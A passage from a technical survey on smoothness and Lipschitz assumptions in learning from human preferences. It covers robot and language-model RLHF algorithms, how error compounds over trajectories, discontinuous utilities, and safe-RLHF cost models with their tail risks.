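where Φ is again the standard normal distribution function. Its slope is the bell curve e^(−θ²/2)/√(2π), which is never above 1/√(2π), or about 0.4. The slope itself changes at a rate of at most about 0.24, so V is β-smooth with β = 0.24.

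This single jump is the worst case for the slope. If the policy has standard deviation s, the slope of V is at most about 0.4/s for any utility between 0 and 1, however many jumps it has, and the slope changes at a rate of at most about 0.48/s². Zhang and Ying's second condition can therefore hold without any assumption about how utility varies between trajectories.

The button example shows the drawback of smoothing. Let a be the position of the fingertip in centimetres, and let the utility be 1 if the fingertip lands within 1 cm of the button's centre and 0 otherwise. If s is 1, even a policy aimed at the centre presses the button only 68% of the time. Reducing s to 0.5 raises this to 95%, and reducing s to 0.25 raises it above 99.9%. But each halving of s doubles the bound on the slope and quadruples the bound on β, so the algorithm must take smaller steps.

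The slope is almost zero far from the button. With s = 1 and an aim 5 cm off centre, the robot presses the button about 3 times in 100,000 tries, and the slope is about 0.0001 per centimetre. This policy could still satisfy ZPG's guarantee, because its gradient is almost zero.

*PARL* rules out such cases by assumption. It repeatedly adjusts a reward model and retrains the policy on it, taking into account that the new policy will produce different trajectories for people to compare. The analysis depends on how the trained policy shifts when the reward model changes, so *PARL* assumes that utility is Lipschitz in the reward model's parameters, and that the policy and the first two derivatives of its log-probabilities are Lipschitz in the policy's parameters. These conditions still allow the reward to jump between nearby trajectories. If a reward model outputs w for pressing the button and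 zero for missing it, that output is Lipschitz in w with constant 1 but jumps at the button's edge.

The most demanding assumption in *PARL* is the Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition. It requires the squared length of the gradient to be at least a fixed multiple of the gap between the current policy and the best one, so that the search can't stall at a poor policy. The paper cites earlier work showing that the condition holds for some common types of policy. But the condition fails in the button example, where the gradient vanishes far from the button while the gap stays large. Assuming the condition lets *PARL* prove a fast rate, with the average squared gradient falling like 1/T. The proof also assumes that the algorithm can compute its gradients exactly, but in practice it has to estimate them from samples.

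Language models choose their responses at random, so the average utility is the sum of each response's probability times its utility. This sum changes smoothly with the probabilities even if one word separates a very good response from a very bad one. Whether the probabilities change smoothly with the parameters depends on the network. In the simplest case, a softmax policy with one parameter per response, changing one parameter changes each probability by at most a quarter as much. This kind of condition concerns only the policy, so researchers can prove it without knowing anything about people's preferences, as *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback* does.

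### Learning when the link is unknown

Sign-SZPO keeps the random changes to the policy but doesn't use the inverse link. It estimates only which of the two policies is better. At each update, judges compare N pairs of batches and pick the batch in each pair with the higher average utility. Each pair has one batch of D trajectories from each policy. If most votes favour the new policy, the parameters move in the direction of the change. Otherwise, they move in the opposite direction.

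A flat link at large utility differences is no longer a problem. Zhang and Ying need the slope to be positive only at a tie, where the logistic link is steepest. They also assume that the link is symmetric, increasing and β-smooth, which rules out judges who never make mistakes. With the best choice of μ, the average length of the gradient, again at a randomly picked policy, is at most of order

√d · [√(H/T) + 1/(√σ'(0) · N^(1/4)) + √ε_D]

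up to logarithmic factors.

- √(H/T) is the cost of a limited number of updates. Four times as many updates halve it.
- 1/(√σ'(0) · N^(1/4)) is the error from a limited number of votes, where σ'(0) is the link's slope at a tie. Sixteen times as many votes halve it. It is also smaller if judges are better at telling similar batches apart.
- √ε_D reflects how well batches represent the policies that produced them. Roughly, ε_D is the smallest gap in average utility at which the votes reliably favour the better policy. It is at most of order H/√D, so batches sixteen times as large halve the bound on this term.

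The factor √d makes the whole bound larger for policies with more parameters. The last two errors appear under square roots because of the choice of μ. If e is their combined size before taking the root, the bound contains e/μ + μd, which has a minimum of 2√(de) at μ = √(e/d).

Wang and colleagues' example of an unknown link shows why the last term can't be dropped. If judges compare single trajectories, the gamble beats the certain outcome with probability 0.61 × 0.7 + 0.39 × 0.2 = 0.505, so the majority favours the gamble, which is the wrong choice under the logistic link. Large batches solve the problem because their average utilities get close to those of the policies. Sign-SZPO therefore works without knowledge of the link, but judges must make a harder comparison, and Zhang and Ying concede that people may not average large batches accurately.

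The number of votes is also a problem in theory. With 100 parameters and a logistic link, reducing the second part of the bound to 0.1 takes about 1.6 billion votes per update, ignoring constants. In practice, Sign-SZPO did well on two simulated robots, HalfCheetah and Hopper, with one comparison of two trajectories per update, after starting from a policy that imitated expert behaviour. When the simulated judges used the logistic link, as ZPG assumes, ZPG had slightly higher returns than Sign-SZPO on both robots. When the judges used a linear link instead, ZPG's returns fell by 388 and 248, while Sign-SZPO's fell by about 50 and were now higher than ZPG's.

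| Robot and link | ZPG | Sign-SZPO |
|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, logistic | 1,734 | 1,589 |
| HalfCheetah, linear | 1,346 | 1,542 |
| Hopper, logistic | 3,079 | 3,055 |
| Hopper, linear | 2,831 | 3,006 |

These tasks were nearly deterministic, so single trajectories were more informative than they would be in general. In the 2026 version of the paper, Zhang and Ying present the experiments as a proof of concept, not as validation with people.

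### Doing without a utility

If people's choices form cycles, there may be no best policy in the usual sense. In that case, Wang and colleagues look for a von Neumann winner, which is a policy, usually random, that wins at least half the time on average against every other policy. In the earlier example of three trajectories that beat each other in a cycle, the winner picks each of them a third of the time. This approach uses neither a utility nor a link, so it avoids the problem of a link that is too flat.

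When preferences depend only on a trajectory's final state, the learner can find the winner by playing against itself. Two copies of a learning algorithm each produce a trajectory, and a person compares the final states. The copy whose state is preferred gets a reward of 1, and the other gets 0. With S states, A actions and trajectories of H steps, getting within ε of the winner takes on the order of S²·A·H³/ε² comparisons. With infinitely many states and a linear structure in d features, it takes on the order of d^7·H^14/ε^7, so halving ε multiplies the number of comparisons by 128.

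The winner can also differ from the policy with the highest average utility. In the example of the unknown link, the gamble is the winner because it wins 50.5% of the time, even if the logistic utilities are correct and the certain outcome has higher utility on average.

Smoothness matters again when there are infinitely many options. With finitely many, a von Neumann winner always exists. But suppose the options are the numbers from 0 to 1, and the larger number always wins, except that 1 loses to every other number. Any random mixture of these options loses almost every time to some number just below 1, so there is no von Neumann winner. Some condition on the preferences is needed to rule this out, and continuity of the preference function is enough, even without a Lipschitz constant.

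*Conditions on Preference Relations that Guarantee the Existence of Optimal Policies* (Colaço Carr, Panangaden and Precup, 2023) examines when a best policy exists if people can rank policies but no reward function explains the ranking. The robot's owner with lexicographic preferences has such a ranking, since she considers speed only when two options are equally safe. No reward function can produce this ranking through average reward, because if a fast delivery had even slightly more reward than a slow one, a small enough risk of an accident would be worth taking.

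The robot can still have a best policy when its owner's preferences aren't smooth. This is true if the robot has finitely many actions, observations and steps, the owner's ranking is complete and transitive, and mixing the same third prospect into two others never changes which of them the owner prefers. We can then find a best policy by working backwards. We choose the best last action after each possible history, then the best action before it, and so on. The condition on mixtures ensures that improving what happens after one history can't make the whole plan worse.

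This argument uses only the order of the options, so it needs no Lipschitz constant, link function or utility. But it proves only that a best policy exists. A learner would still need a way to find that policy from noisy comparisons, and no finite number of comparisons could distinguish an owner who refuses every risk from one who accepts a risk if it is small enough.

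## How small differences grow over a trajectory

One can try to prove that utility changes gradually from one trajectory to the next, rather than assume it. If the per-step reward, the dynamics (the rule that turns a state and an action into the next state) and the policy all change gradually, then so does the return. The proof is short, but the Lipschitz constant it gives can be too large to be useful.

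### The bound, step by step

A distance between trajectories that sums the gaps at every step already accounts for any growth in those gaps. Growth becomes a problem when we know only that two trajectories started close together. This is the case when a learner predicts how people will judge a motion the robot hasn't yet made.

Suppose the next state changes by at most Ls times any change in the current state and at most La times any change in the action. The policy is deterministic and Lipschitz in the state with constant Lπ. Two runs start a distance δ apart.

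1. The policy's first actions in the two runs differ by at most Lπ·δ.
2. The next states differ by at most Ls·δ because of the gap in states, plus La·Lπ·δ because of the gap in actions. The gap therefore grows by at most a factor K = Ls + La·Lπ.
3. The same reasoning applies at every later step, so after t steps the gap is at most K^t·δ.
4. If the reward has constant Lr in the state, the rewards at step t differ by at most Lr·K^t·δ. Adding these up over H steps gives the return's constant, Lr(1 + K + K² + ... + K^(H−1)).
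5. The link multiplies this by its own constant, which is 1/4 for the logistic link.

If the reward also depends on the action, Lr becomes the reward's Lipschitz constant in the state plus Lπ times its Lipschitz constant in the action. When K is below 1, the sum never exceeds 1/(1 − K). When K is 1, it equals H, and when K is above 1, it grows exponentially with H. A text response that counts as a single action has H = 1, so there are no later steps over which differences can grow.

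The same sum describes how other small differences build up. Asadi and colleagues use it for a robot that plans with a learned model of its environment. If the model's prediction is off by at most Δ at each step, after n steps it is off by at most Δ(1 + K + ... + K^(n−1)), where K is now the smaller of the Lipschitz constants of the model and the true dynamics. *Truly Deterministic Policy Optimization* (Saleh, Ghaffari and colleagues, 2022) applies the sum to two slightly different policies that start from the same state.

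### Why the bound can be far too high

In a simple example, a cart's position s should be 0. Each push a moves the cart to s' = s + 0.5a, and the policy is a = −0.4s. The reward is −|s|, which has Lipschitz constant 1. A trajectory lasts 20 steps.

Here Ls is 1, La is 0.5 and Lπ is 0.4, so K = 1 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 1.2. The return's constant is at most (1.2^20 − 1)/0.2, or about 187, and the logistic link reduces this bound to about 47 for the preference function. But substituting the policy into the dynamics gives s' = s − 0.2s = 0.8s, so the gap between two runs shrinks by a fifth at each step. The return's true constant is therefore (1 − 0.8^20)/0.2, or about 4.9, and the preference function's is at most about 1.2.

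If two runs start 0.1 apart, their returns differ by at most 0.49, so people choose the better run at most 62% of the time. The first bound, however, allows any preference between them, since 47 × 0.1 is far more than 1/2.

The bound is too high because a Lipschitz constant limits the size of the policy's response but not its direction. The policy pushes the cart back towards 0, which cancels part of the gap, but the bound adds the effect of this push to the gap instead of subtracting it. The table shows the result for four policies.

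| Policy | K from separate constants | Bound on the return's constant | True growth per step | True constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a = 0.4s (pushes away from 0) | 1.2 | 187 | 1.2 | 187 |
| a = 0 (never pushes) | 1 | 20 | 1 | 20 |
| a = −0.4s (corrects partly) | 1.2 | 187 | 0.8 | 4.9 |
| a = −2s (corrects in one step) | 2 | about 1,050,000 | 0 | 1 |

The bound is exact for the policy that pushes the cart away, so no bound that uses only the constants can be tighter. It is loosest for the best policy, because a strong correction requires a large Lπ, which also increases the bound.

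Saleh and colleagues avoid this problem by defining the growth factor with the policy already in place, which gives 0.8 for our cart. They also let the factor change over time. Suppose it is 1.5 for five steps, while a robot swings through an unstable position, and 0.8 for the other 15. The return's constant is then about 50, compared with about 6,600 if the factor were 1.5 for all 20 steps. However, this approach requires knowing or measuring how the robot behaves under each policy, whereas the separate constants can come from separate sources.

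### How researchers keep the constant finite

Many analyses discount later rewards, multiplying the reward at step t by γ^t for some γ below 1. The return's constant is then at most

Lr/(1 − γK), provided that γ(Ls + La·Lπ) < 1

For the cart, where K = 1.2, the bound is finite only if γ is below 0.83, so a reward ten steps ahead counts less than a sixth as much as an immediate one. With the more usual γ = 0.99, the bound is infinite, although the true constant is only 4.8. Someone who watches a short clip also has little reason to discount as steeply as γ < 0.83 implies, because dropping the cup near the end of the clip is still a failure.

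Many papers use versions of this condition. *DeepMDP* (2019), on learning compressed descriptions of an environment, requires the transition constant to be below 1/γ, but notes that this is unnecessary when episodes end after a finite time. For continuous time, *On the Stability of Lipschitz Continuous Control Problems* (Cho and Kim, 2024) requires the discount rate to exceed the Lipschitz constant of the dynamics. Saleh and colleagues use the condition to simplify a proof, but call it "overly restrictive and unnecessary" and replace it by requiring that growth factors don't stay above 1 indefinitely.

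Another option is to assume that gaps shrink by themselves. *Improved Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Smooth Kernels* (2026) assumes a transition constant below 1 so that the bound doesn't depend on the horizon, H. This assumption rules out even our cart, whose constant is exactly 1 because it stays where it is unless pushed.

*No-Regret Reinforcement Learning in Smooth MDPs* (2024) proves that, without such assumptions, every regret bound that covers all environments with Lipschitz rewards and dynamics must grow exponentially with the horizon. The proof starts from a problem with a single choice, whose payoff has a Lipschitz constant of about L^(H−2). The proof scales the payoff down until it changes slowly, stores it in the state, and lets the dynamics multiply the state by L at each step until the payoff is back to a normal size. Each step has a small Lipschitz constant, but the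 learner still faces the original steep problem, whose constant is about 262,000 when L = 2 and H = 20. *Projection by Convolution* (2024) applies the same construction to the number of samples a learner needs.

Random dynamics can prevent differences from growing exponentially. Suppose that normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ shifts the state at each step. If two next states have means δ apart, their distributions overlap, and the probability of any event differs between them by at most about 0.4δ/σ. If all later rewards add up to between 0 and H, their expected sum differs by at most about 0.4Hδ/σ, which grows only linearly with H. *Model-based Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control with Posterior Sampling* (2020) proves a bound of this type, and *Kernel-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2020) notes that its own constant would grow only linearly if neighbouring states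 had nearly the same distribution of next states. But the bound is useful only if the noise is large enough. With H = 20 and σ = 0.01, it is about 800δ.

### Assumptions that hide the growth

Some papers assume directly that the value function is Lipschitz. The value of a state is the expected return from that state onwards, so a single Lipschitz constant covers all the remaining steps. *Adaptive Discretization in Online Reinforcement Learning* (2021) derives that constant as the reward's constant times a sum of powers of the transition constant, one for each remaining step. *Model-based Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control with Posterior Sampling* criticises a 2014 paper by Osband and Van Roy for assuming a Lipschitz value function without examining how its constant depends on the horizon. A regret bound that contains such a constant can appear to grow slowly with the horizon when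 it actually grows exponentially.

*On Online Learning in Kernelized Markov Decision Processes* (2019) assumes that the learner knows an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant. In *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning*, Dann, Mansour and Mohri (2026) assume that one constant holds for every policy under consideration, which they call "a standard assumption". In an appendix, they derive such constants from smooth rewards and dynamics.

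Even with smooth rewards and dynamics, nearby starting states can have very different returns if the policy is discontinuous. Suppose our cart has reward s and its policy pushes right (a = 1) when s is at least 0 and left (a = −1) otherwise. Starting from 0, the return over 20 steps is 95. Starting just to the left of 0, it is about −95. A single Lipschitz constant can therefore hold for a whole class of policies here only if the class excludes policies like this one.

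In *Efficient Model-Based Reinforcement Learning through Optimistic Policy Search and Planning*, Curi, Berkenkamp and Krause (2020) explicitly assume that the dynamics, the reward and every policy are Lipschitz. Their regret bound contains factors raised to the power of the horizon, which they describe as a trade-off for a practical algorithm. A similar method by Chowdhury and Gopalan requires the value function's Lipschitz constant in advance, a requirement they call "restrictive and impractical".

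They also argue that their continuity assumption is "not restrictive", because designers choose the policies, most reward functions in use are smooth, and discontinuous ones are very hard to optimise. This defence is reasonable when an engineer writes the reward, but weaker when the reward has to match people's judgements, because any jump in those judgements is still there however hard it is to optimise.

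### When policies respond gradually

Designers can guarantee that a policy is Lipschitz in the state. A standard neural network with finite weights alternates between multiplying by a matrix and applying a simple function such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and has a Lipschitz constant of 1. The network's constant is therefore at most the product of the matrices' constants. But four layers that each stretch distances by a factor of up to 10 allow a constant of 10,000, so the guarantee is weak unless the designer also keeps the constant small.

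Engineers limit a policy's Lipschitz constant because policies trained in simulation tend to make real robots shake. He and Nakamura trained a Unitree G1 humanoid to walk with no limit, with a single limit on how strongly the policy responds, and with limits derived from how stiff the robot should be in each direction. They compared the policies in 1,024 simulated environments.

| | No limit | Single limit | Stiffness limits (three settings) |
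|---|---|---|---|
| Jitter in the actions (× 10⁴) | 4.13 | 3.52 | 3.03 to 3.19 |
| Jitter in joint velocity (× 10⁵) | 1.68 | 1.74 | 1.84 to 2.03 |
| Energy | 7.58 | 5.09 | 4.77 to 4.99 |

The limits reduced action jitter and average energy use, though energy use varied widely and joint velocities became slightly more jittery. On the physical robot, a dropped 2.5 kg weight jerked the hand, which settled in 1.2 seconds with stiffness limits and 2.4 seconds without. When the robot stepped on soft pads, its body rotation fluctuated about half as much with the limits.

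However, the constant can be too small. The single limit was 2.0, and lowering it further made the robot unstable. The system s' = 1.1s + 0.5a shows why. Its state drifts away from 0 without control, and the policy a = −ks changes the growth factor from 1.1 to 1.1 − 0.5k. This factor is below 1 only if k exceeds 0.2, so the state keeps growing under any policy of this form with a smaller constant.

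The stiffness limits also show that a robot may need a responsive policy to react gently to a push. A motor controller pulls each joint towards a target angle, and the policy sets the target. If someone pushes a joint by a small angle and the policy shifts the target half as far in the same direction, the joint feels half as stiff as it would if the policy didn't respond. He and Nakamura therefore limit the combined response of the policy and the controller, much as Saleh and colleagues use the combined growth factor.

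A local limit is another option. *Enhancing Control Policy Smoothness by Aligning Actions with Predictions from Preceding States* penalises differences between the actions for states that could have followed the same previous state. On two tasks, this made actions smoother with little or no loss of return. On Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, a score for rapid oscillation fell from 0.857 to 0.712 while the average return rose from 3,330 to 3,478. On a two-legged robot, the score fell from 0.836 to 0.715 and the return fell by about 1%.

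### When the best policy has to switch

In other tasks, the best action changes abruptly. A robot driving towards a pillar should pass on the left if it starts slightly left of centre, and on the right if it starts slightly right of centre. As the starting position shifts from one side to the other, a continuous deterministic policy has to go through every steering angle in between, including straight ahead.

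*Discontinuity-Sensitive Optimal Control Learning by Mixture of Experts* (2018) demonstrates this with a simulated quadcopter and a spherical obstacle. As the starting point moves, the best path switches from above the sphere to below it. A single neural network trained on the best paths predicted a path through the sphere. Several networks, each covering part of the space, together predicted the switch, although their paths still grazed the sphere. *A Model for Optimal Human Navigation with Stochastic Effects* (2020) finds a similar switch for a simulated walker, at the point where going around an obstacle and walking towards it are equally good.

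A Lipschitz policy loses less when its constant is larger. Suppose the robot clears the pillar if it steers by at least 0.5 in either direction, and the policy is a = Lπ·s near the centre, where s is the robot's offset in metres. The robot then hits the pillar from any start within 0.5/Lπ of the centre. This strip is 10 cm wide if Lπ is 10 per metre and 1 cm wide if Lπ is 100. But with the cart's dynamics, even Lπ = 10 raises K to 6, and the bound on the return becomes useless after a few steps. The designer therefore has to choose between a policy that performs well near the switch and a constant small enough to give a useful bound.

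A random policy can avoid this problem. The robot goes left or right at random, and the probability of going left falls gradually from 1 to 0 across the strip. The distribution of actions then changes gradually with the state, yet the robot never drives straight ahead. Choosing at random also loses little, because both sides are almost equally good near the centre.

Limiting how fast actions change over time is different from limiting how fast a policy changes across states. A robot can start steering left gradually and stay on that side, even if its policy jumps between neighbouring starting points. Cho and Kim prove that, for bounded and Lipschitz dynamics and rewards, the best return achievable under a limit on how fast actions change approaches the unrestricted optimum as the limit is relaxed. Their result supports actions that are smooth in time, but it doesn't show that policies have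 to be smooth in the state.

The best policy can also jump without causing a jump in the return. If the cart's reward is |s| and pushes are limited to between −1 and 1, the best policy pushes right from any positive position and left from any negative one. It therefore jumps at 0, but the return is about 95 on both sides. In general, if the best plan from one state is available from a neighbouring state, copying its actions gives nearly the same return, and the gap between the two trajectories grows by at most a factor of Ls per step. This is why the formula in *Adaptive Discretization in Online Reinforcement Learning*, which concerns the best possible value, doesn't contain Lπ. Proofs about optimal returns can therefore drop the assumption of a Lipschitz policy, though proofs about a particular policy's return usually still need it.

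The best policy can also change abruptly when the reward changes slightly. *The Policy Cliff* (2025) considers a language model policy that chooses with equal probability among all the best actions. If two replies tie for best, each has probability 1/2, but the slightest increase in the reward for one raises its probability to 1. A tiny error in the estimated utility can therefore change the system's behaviour completely, although the loss in utility is also tiny.

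### When the dynamics jump

If the dynamics are discontinuous, Ls is infinite and the bound fails from the first step. *Enhancing Control Policy Smoothness by Aligning Actions with Predictions from Preceding States* justifies assuming smooth dynamics on the grounds that this is realistic under most conditions and common in controller design. The assumption is plausible for a drone in open air or an arm moving through empty space, but less so for robots that walk or handle objects, because making and breaking contact can change velocities almost instantly.

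Some of these jumps hardly matter to anyone watching. If two balls fall from heights of 1 metre and 1.001 metres, the first bounces about 0.2 milliseconds before the second. Between the two bounces, their velocities differ by almost 9 metres per second if they lose no energy. Once the second ball bounces, the gap nearly disappears. Measuring the gap between the bounces would suggest an enormous Lipschitz constant, although the two motions look the same.

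Other jumps last, such as when a cup tips over or a robot trips on a step that its foot nearly cleared. According to *Nonsmooth optimal value and policy functions in mechanical systems* (2017), if the cost of an action is discontinuous in the state, the best achievable cost and the best policy are generally discontinuous too.

Random variation in the robot's movements can smooth the average return even here, just as a random policy does. But people compare individual clips, and in each clip the robot either trips or doesn't.

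## What a jump in the preferences costs a learner

A learner's assumption that utility is Lipschitz is false when people's preferences jump. Some jumps do almost no harm, but others can keep the learner from noticing a very good option or a disastrous one.

### When the best option is next to a jump

Suppose a robot carries a cup at a speed x between 0 and 1. People like fast deliveries, but the cup spills above 0.8, so utility is x up to 0.8 and 0 beyond it. The link is linear, so Γ = 1/2. The learner uses ARC-DUELLI, Sharma and colleagues' elimination algorithm, which discards cells whose win rate against a fixed opponent is too low. The learner wrongly assumes that utility has Lipschitz constant 1.

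When the cells are 1/32 wide, the best speed falls in the cell from 0.78125 to 0.8125. The cup stays upright in 60% of this cell, where utility averages 0.79. It spills in the rest, where utility is 0, so the whole cell averages about 0.47. The neighbouring cell, from 0.75 to 0.78125, has no spills and averages about 0.77. Under the linear link, the win rates of the two cells differ by half the difference in utility, or about 0.15. This exceeds the threshold of 2r(1 + Γ) = 2 × 1/32 × 1.5, or about 0.094, so the algorithm discards the cell that contains the best speed.

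The proof that the best cell survives requires the cell's expected win rate to be within Γr, here 0.016, of the win rate of every option in the cell. In this example, the cell's expected win rate is 0.16 below the win rate of the best speed, ten times the gap the proof allows.

Yet the learner loses very little. The neighbouring cell survives, and its top speed is within 0.02 of the best one. People would prefer the best speed to it only 50.9% of the time. The regret guarantee still fails, because average regret per comparison levels off at about 0.02 instead of falling to zero.

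The result also depends on the grid. If the cup spilled above 0.8125, where two cells meet, the algorithm would never discard the best cell. Assuming a higher Lipschitz constant also reduces the loss. With L = 4, the threshold at this width is 0.19, so the algorithm keeps the best cell. It then discards the best cell when cells are half as wide, but loses only 0.003. In each case the loss is small because utility rises gradually up to the jump, so speeds just below the best one are almost as good.

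### Narrow peaks and narrow disasters

The learner can lose far more utility when a good region is much narrower than the cells. Suppose utility is x/2, except in a strip 0.001 wide near x = 0.1, where it is 1. When the cells are 1/16 wide, the cell containing the strip has an average utility of about 0.06, and the best cell averages 0.48. Their win rates differ by 0.21, which exceeds the threshold of 0.19, so the algorithm discards the cell containing the strip. It ends up with a utility of about 0.5, although an option in the strip would beat its choice 75% of the time.

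If T is 10^8, the algorithm makes at least 75,000 comparisons in that cell, and about 1,200 of them involve the strip. But it uses only the cell's average, which the strip raises by just 0.015.

Other methods would also have trouble finding the strip without a hint about where it is, because a hundred random options have only a 10% chance of including one from it. The false assumption is only one reason the learner misses the strip, but it also makes the learner wrongly conclude that it has missed nothing.

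In the third case, a mostly good cell contains a narrow disastrous region. Suppose 1% of the motions in a cell injure someone, and the rest tie with the opponent. However terrible the injuries are, they lower the cell's win rate from 50% to no less than 49.5%, because a motion can't win less than 0% of its comparisons. The cell therefore still looks like one of the best. When ARC-DUELLI stops exploring, it repeats one option drawn from the cell it rates highest. If it picks this cell, it has a 1% chance of repeating a motion that injures people. A robot that kept varying its motion within the cell would injure someone about 100 times in 10,000 deliveries.

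More comparisons wouldn't fix this, because they would only measure the same average more precisely. If the rare failure were a few spilled drops, the learner's choice might be acceptable. So a false smoothness assumption does little harm when the options beside the jump are nearly as good as the best one. It can do serious harm when the affected region is narrow compared with the cells and contains either something much better or something that must never happen.

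### Smoothness only near the best option

One way to handle jumps is to make weaker assumptions. In *X-Armed Bandits* (2010), Bubeck, Munos and colleagues introduced hierarchical optimistic optimization (HOO) for learners that receive numerical payoffs. HOO repeatedly splits the space of options in half and gives each cell an optimistic score, which is its average payoff so far plus one allowance for random error and another for how much the payoff could vary within a cell of that size. At each step, HOO follows the highest scores down to a small cell, tries an option there and updates the scores.

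The payoff only has to be Lipschitz in a weak sense. At a distance ℓ from the best option, it can be at most ℓ lower. Around other options, the payoff can jump. If an option is 0.3 worse than the best, its close neighbours can be up to 0.6 worse than the best. A second version, local-HOO, requires such a condition only near the best options and allows any jumps elsewhere.

If the payoff has finitely many peaks and the designer knows how steeply it falls away from them, the regret of local-HOO after n steps is of order √n, up to logarithmic factors. The number of coordinates, D, affects only the constant, which grows exponentially with D. If the designer assumes a linear fall when the true one is quadratic, the exponent of n rises from 1/2 to 2/3 with two coordinates and to 6/7 with ten. Assuming more smoothness than there is removes the guarantee, and Bubeck and colleagues warn that the algorithm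 may get stuck at a poor peak, possibly forever. *Black-box optimization of noisy functions with unknown smoothness* (2026) describes POO, a method from 2015 that uses HOO as a subroutine and doesn't require the smoothness as an input.

Local smoothness would help if people liked a speed of 0.3 best and the cup spilled only at speeds above 0.8. It doesn't help in the original example, where utility falls from 0.8 to 0 right at the best speed, because Bubeck and colleagues' condition rules out sudden large drops there. This is a serious limitation in robotics, where the best motion is often the fastest one that doesn't spill or the shortest one that clears an obstacle.

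HOO also needs numerical payoffs, and there appears to be no published version for comparisons. A learner could create payoffs by comparing every option with the same opponent and counting a win as 1 and a loss as 0. The option with the highest utility has the highest win rate, so this could find a good option. But the learner would have to keep showing people that opponent, which adds to the regret at every step unless the opponent is nearly the best option.

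### Jumps in different places

A different approach allows jumps at the best option, as long as they don't all occur in the same place. *Dispersion for Data-Driven Algorithm Design, Online Learning, and Private Optimization* (Balcan, Dick and Vitercik, 2017) studies a learner that faces a new utility function in each of T rounds, as it might with a new user each time. Each function is piecewise Lipschitz, meaning that it has Lipschitz constant L within each of several regions but can jump at the borders between them. The functions are (w, k)-dispersed if every ball of radius w contains jumps from at most k of them.

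Let H be the range of utility, and compare the option that is best over all T rounds with another option at most w away. At most k of the functions jump between the two, and each of those costs at most H. Each of the others costs at most Lw. So the total utility of the second option is lower by at most

Hk + TLw

The learner can therefore lay a grid with spacing w over the space and look for the best grid point. In d dimensions, if it sees only the utility of the option it chose, and w and k are in the right range, its regret is of order T^((d+1)/(d+2)), up to logarithmic factors. No algorithm can achieve a better exponent even when every function is Lipschitz everywhere, so dispersed jumps don't increase it.

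Cutoffs that differ between people can satisfy this condition. Suppose 10,000 people each have a minimum distance at which they accept a robot passing, and these distances are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 10 cm. Any interval 1 cm wide contains at most about 400 cutoffs, so moving the robot by 1 cm changes the verdicts of at most about 4% of people. But if everyone objects to the same spilled cup, all 10,000 functions jump in the same place, so k = T and the bound does not rule out the maximum possible loss.

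Dispersion thus mainly covers jumps that averaging over people would smooth anyway. But its bound also holds when users don't arrive in random order, and the jumps need to be spread out only near the best option.

Some condition of this kind is necessary because, as *Semi-bandit Optimization in the Dispersed Setting* (2019) points out, regret can't always grow more slowly than T when the functions are only piecewise Lipschitz. Suppose each round has a cutoff, with utility 1 on one side and 0 on the other, and a coin toss decides which side is good. An opponent places each cutoff inside the interval of options that have been good in every round so far. The learner can only guess, so it picks a good option half the time on average, while some option is good in every round. Dispersion forbids cutoffs from crowding into an ever smaller interval, as they do here.

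*Canopy* (2026) adapts the idea to tree searches like HOO. If a function has K jumps, at most K cells at each level contain one. The algorithm adds an extra allowance to the cells where it detects a jump, and its regret is the usual rate for smooth functions plus a penalty that depends on the number of jumps. This nearly fits the cup example, where the cell containing the speed 0.8 would get the extra allowance. But with two or more coordinates, a jump usually occurs along a line or a surface, which crosses more cells as they shrink, so no fixed K bounds the number of cells that contain a jump at every level.

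Both methods use direct observations of utility. Neither appears to have a version for pairwise comparisons, and such a version of *Canopy* would first have to detect jumps from noisy win rates.

### Modelling the jump separately

The third repair is to ask people about the jump. Suppose they report whether the cup spilled as well as which delivery they prefer. If the learner leaves spills out of its averages, the average utility of the cell with the best speed rises from 0.47 to 0.79. This is above its neighbour's 0.77, so the learner keeps the cell. The learner can treat utility as smooth among deliveries without spills and learn separately where spills occur.

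This approach already has versions for comparisons. Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, applied it to language models. Annotators first label each response as safe or unsafe, using 14 categories of harm. They then compare two responses twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. The helpfulness comparisons train a reward model, and the harmlessness comparisons and safety labels train a cost model C. The cost model gives

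P(A is more harmful than B) = σ(C(A) − C(B))

P(A is unsafe) = σ(C(A))

A cost of zero therefore marks the border between safe and unsafe. The model's output can change gradually across this border, because the abrupt switch from safe to unsafe comes from the rule that costs must not exceed zero.

Dai and colleagues originally aim to maximise the average reward while keeping the cost of every response at or below zero. Since this is hard to guarantee with reinforcement learning, they limit the average cost instead, with an adjustable safety margin. A policy can meet this limit and still produce rare disasters. If 99 responses have cost −1 and one has cost 50, the average is −0.49, which satisfies the limit when the margin is zero. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) adds a probabilistic guarantee that the limit holds, but the limit still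 applies to the expected cost.

The gap between the average and the worst cases can be large. In *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, Tetteh and Fleming (2026) trained simulated robots to navigate around hazards, using five standard algorithms that limit the average cost. The cost came from the simulator, not from people. The limit was 25 per episode, but the worst 10% of episodes averaged between 110 and 455. Most of the policies also exceeded the limit on average. One algorithm met it, with an average of 19, but its worst 10% of episodes averaged 139, and it earned about a ninth of the return of the best policies.

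On the navigation tasks, the return collapsed under stricter limits before the worst episodes became acceptable. But on some simulated running tasks, several methods made the worst episodes safe and kept a high return. Tetteh and Fleming suggest that this works when a policy can reliably produce episodes that are both safe and successful. A separate constraint can't help much if such episodes are too rare.

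### How bad is the bad side?

A cost model also has to learn how much worse outcomes are on the bad side of a jump, and comparisons can't show this if judges never make mistakes. Li, Ruan and Geng (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference*, argue that Bradley–Terry models therefore underestimate the average cost. The distribution of true costs tends to have a long upper tail, since one collision often leads to others, but the distribution of learned costs is roughly symmetric.

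One remedy is to add a "dead zone" δ to the loss. The standard loss treats σ(C) as the probability that a trajectory with learned cost C is unsafe, while the modified loss uses σ(C − δ). If an unsafe trajectory has a learned cost of 1, the standard probability is already 73%, so training pushes the cost up only weakly. With δ = 1, the probability is 50%, and the push is almost twice as strong.

The table shows the average cost per episode in three simulated navigation tasks.

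| Task | Limit | True costs known | Bradley–Terry costs | With dead zone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | 20 | 20.7 | 27.0 | 18.5 |
| Push | 35 | 36.2 | 41.9 | 34.9 |
| Button | 40 | 38.3 | 50.8 | 37.5 |

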